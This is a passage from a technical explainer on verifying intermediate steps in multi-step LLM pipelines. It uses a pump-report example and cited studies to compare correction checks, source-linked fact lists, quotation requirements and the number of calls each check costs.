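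The checks at the three handoffs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative, and that the third check isn't worth running. But judging by their confidence intervals, these percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including those that had already disappeared. The outputs that the three checks examined still contained 96.8%, 70.2% and 24.6% of the planted errors, so the checks flagged roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the errors that remained, which is a far less steep decline.

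Repeating the check added little, because the same program with the same reference values tends to miss the same errors, for instance when a figure appears in different units. The first check missed 24.6% of the errors, and the two later checks together caught only about 6% of those. A second check needs a different method to catch many of the errors the first one missed.

The quality rating was lower because some corrections left gaps in the report. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next model removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. A gap would be the right result for the pump's installation date, but the rating measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report with false figures could score higher than a correct one with gaps.

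*ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how models reason, indirectly supports early correction. Models checked their work an average of 19.1 times during the reasoning and 6.1 times after finishing the answer. When a model corrected a step midway, the new statement was more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Earlier research had found that checks of a finished answer mostly restate it. The study observed what models do unprompted, and the early and late checks did not deal with the same errors.

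### What the corrector needs to see

Suppose the first step lists facts from the engineer's note, including the invented installation date. The second step knows that the report is due on 10 March and works out that this is seven days after the shutdown. Whether a corrector handles these two claims properly depends on what it has in front of it:

| What the corrector sees | "Installed in 2009" | "The report is due seven days after the shutdown" |
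|---|---|---|
| Only the previous step's output | Passes, because the list contains it | Passes |
| Only the original note | Fails | Fails, because the note doesn't mention 10 March |
| The note, the due date and the earlier steps | Fails | Passes, once the corrector has checked the sum |

In an early system, Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2022, *Learning to Decompose*) trained a small model to answer yes-or-no questions by first writing up to three relevant facts. After each fact, GPT-3 received that fact without the source or the question, along with a few worked examples and the instruction "Fix the input sentence with correct facts if there are factual errors". The corrected facts were then part of the small model's input when it wrote the next one. One of the worked examples leaves a sentence unchanged, which shows that not every sentence needs editing.

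Correcting the facts raised accuracy from 62.9% to 70.3% on one set of questions and from 69.0% to 81.0% on another. The prompt was general, so the experiment shows that one wording can help at every intermediate step. But GPT-3 was more than 200 times larger than the model whose facts it corrected, so some of the gain came from GPT-3 having learned more facts. Zhou and colleagues also did not try correcting all the facts at the end instead.

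The question was hidden so that GPT-3 could repair a fact but couldn't use the question to work out the answer or choose which facts were relevant. A similar restriction might help with the pump list, because a corrector that isn't told the next step needs a cause may be less likely to leave one in. But hiding the source could cause errors. GPT-3 corrected sentences against what it had learned about the world, so it might accept 2009 or replace it with another year. One of the worked examples changes "over 50,000 people" to "over 73,000 people", even though a town with 73,000 people also has over 50,000. GPT-3 could also miss errors about the world. For a question about stoning, one corrected set of facts includes the claim that people don't use stones as punishment.

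*SAFE* (2026) gives a checking model the question, the source passages and all the reasoning so far. For each new step, the checking model returns a verdict, an explanation of any error and advice for the revision. If the step fails, the writing model revises it before continuing.

Even with this information, a corrector can flag the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step may look reasonable given the problem and the steps already accepted, and cause a visible conflict only later. If a corrector accepts the invented 2009 date and then rejects "the seal had lasted since 2009", deleting the second claim leaves the invented date in place. The corrector should therefore also recheck the claims that a rejected claim relies on.

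### Separate lists for facts and conclusions

A pipeline can make this easier by keeping source facts apart from the conclusions that later steps draw from them:

| Label | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Lopez inspected the pump on 3 March | "inspected the Elm Street pump on 3 March" |
| Fact 2 | The pump was switched off on the afternoon of 3 March | "switched off that afternoon", with the date from fact 1 |
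| Conclusion 1 | The report is due seven days after the shutdown | Fact 2 and the due date of 10 March |

Each fact on the list must cite a passage from the note, and each conclusion must name the facts it depends on. The corrector then checks the facts against the note and the conclusions against the facts they name. If the corrector deletes a fact, a program can find every conclusion that depends on it. No passage in the note gives the installation date, so the model can't list it as a fact or base a later step on it.

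No study here tests two lists in exactly this form. In the closest one, *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported claims through a chain of five calls to small models. Each call had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one without any new evidence. In one version, the models passed on only text. In the other, each claim came with a record of its support status, source, evidence and history. Cao and Dou measured the share of each output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported.

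| Chain of five calls | Unsupported additions at the end, text only | Unsupported additions at the end, with records | Claims with the same meaning, text only | Claims with the same meaning, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 31.1% | 2.1% | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 59.0% | 2.9% | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The records almost eliminated additions, but they did not remove the unsupported claim itself. The system neither checks nor blocks claims, so an invented claim that has a record arrives unchanged, with a label that a later step or a person can act on. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the record helped. Having a field for the claim may encourage a model to copy it, whatever the other fields contain.

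The models sometimes damaged the records. At the fourth step of the mixed chain, only 64.6% of Mistral's outputs preserved all the information. Having a program store the labels and attach them to each prompt is safer than relying on each model to copy them.

#### Why the source has to stay

A record that keeps conclusions without their sources may be impossible to correct. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with shopping sums. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, for a total of $46, but a planted remark gives the pens' subtotal as $27 and leads the model to a total of $55. A new session then receives only a short note about the earlier one and a message that the pens' subtotal is wrong.

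Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 recovered the right total in 99% to 100% of cases when the note kept the items and prices, but never when it kept only the wrong total. Adding filler to make the note with only the wrong total at least as long as the other made no difference, so the gap came from the notes' content rather than their length.

The wrong total was also worse than an empty note. Llama and Grok always declined to answer when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both situations when they replied in free text. When given the wrong total, they also gave no wrong answers if a structured answer field accepted "INSUFFICIENT". But when the field required a number, the six models in that test repeated the wrong total in 49% to 100% of cases. This is a good reason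 to allow "not stated" in every field of a subtask output.

Keeping the wrong conclusion alongside the source slightly reduced recovery for the weaker model, Llama, from 100% of cases to 95%. Claude Sonnet and Opus recovered every time with both. Results varied more when a model had to write the note. With an instruction to keep the source first, recovery was 49% to 88% for notes written by a weak model and 100% for notes written by a leading one. These tests show that a later correction needs the source, but not that a model would find the error by itself, because every correction came from outside and identified the error.

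### Requiring a quotation for every finding

The list of source facts depends on the passages being real. Gero and colleagues had a model quote its evidence, and VERDI has a program compare quotations with the source. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) builds a stricter version of this check into a system that compares records with fixed requirements. A program outside the model stores each finding and lets the model report only conclusions that the stored findings justify.

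In one test, Qwen2.5-32B read 240 clinical trial registrations and software security notices and judged conditions such as whether a trial was open only to adults. For each condition, it had to give a yes-or-no verdict and quote at least eight characters of the text exactly.

The program rejected 72 of the model's 370 findings because the quotations were inexact. Of the 298 it accepted, 30 were still wrong. An exact quotation proves that the words are in the source, but the model can draw the wrong conclusion from them. For the pump list, the model could quote "She found a worn seal" to support the claim that the seal caused the shutdown, and the program would accept it.

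The errors included both false positives and false negatives. In the trial registrations, the model wrongly judged six trials to be for adults only and missed five that were. It also missed five cases where a trial was restricted to one sex or accepted healthy volunteers. In the security notices, it reported 11 product names or version numbers that the text didn't contain and missed three that it did.

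Khosravi and Huo then repeated the test with a second check. The same model received the condition and the source text in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict or quotation. The program accepted a finding only if the two verdicts agreed.

| Result | Quotation only | Quotation and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Findings admitted | 298 | 222 |
| Wrong findings admitted | 30 (10.1%) | 6 (2.7%) |
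| Records with an unjustified final conclusion | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Score for justified conclusions, out of 100 | 57.5 | 55.1 |

The second check refused 19 wrong findings and 46 right ones, which implies a detection rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of about 18%. The deletion formula predicts this imbalance, since about 91% of the findings were already right. The final score fell by only 2.4 points, partly because the system could still report a weaker conclusion when a finding was missing. On average, the second check took 1.2 extra model calls and 3.6% more tokens per record.

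It refused all 12 wrong findings about clinical trials but only 7 of 13 about security notices. The two remaining unjustified conclusions both involved product names in the text that differed from the official names in the registry. The benchmark counts these as errors, though a human reader might accept at least one of the matches.

A separate test on 480 records compares this approach with a check on finished answers. Khosravi and Huo calculated that a perfect final filter, using only the evidence the model had already gathered, could score at most 43.5 out of 100. Their system scored 45.5, or 59.2 when the program also ran the remaining checks itself. Most of the advantage therefore came from collecting missing evidence, which a final filter can't do. In the pump report, such a filter can't restore a shutdown that the first list left out, although it can delete an invented cause.

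### Counting the calls

If each of k steps produces n claims, checking every claim in its own call takes nk calls. With six claims and five steps, the alternatives are:

| Arrangement | Number of calls | Six claims, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim separately, after every step | nk | 30 |
| Each claim separately, after two fact-gathering steps | 2n | 12 |
| Each claim separately, at the end | n | 6 |
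| All claims together, after every step | k | 5 |

These calls are in addition to the five that generate the outputs. Splitting the outputs into claims can take up to five more calls, and revising them can take another five. Every check also needs the source, so with a 5,000-token document, the 30 separate checks would use at least 150,000 input tokens, compared with 25,000 for the five combined checks.

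The number of checks grows faster if each step adds claims to a running list and the corrector rechecks the whole list every time. With n new claims per step and k steps, that takes nk(k + 1)/2 checks, or 90 for six claims per step and five steps. If claims that pass are labeled, the corrector needs to check only the new ones, which brings the total back to 30. It should still recheck an old claim if a later conflict casts doubt on it.

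For a pipeline like the pump example, a reasonable first version would run one combined check after each fact-gathering step and another at the end, with the note in every prompt. With two fact-gathering steps, that is three calls. The early checks can remove the installation date before another step uses it, and the last can look for a cause that a later step invented.
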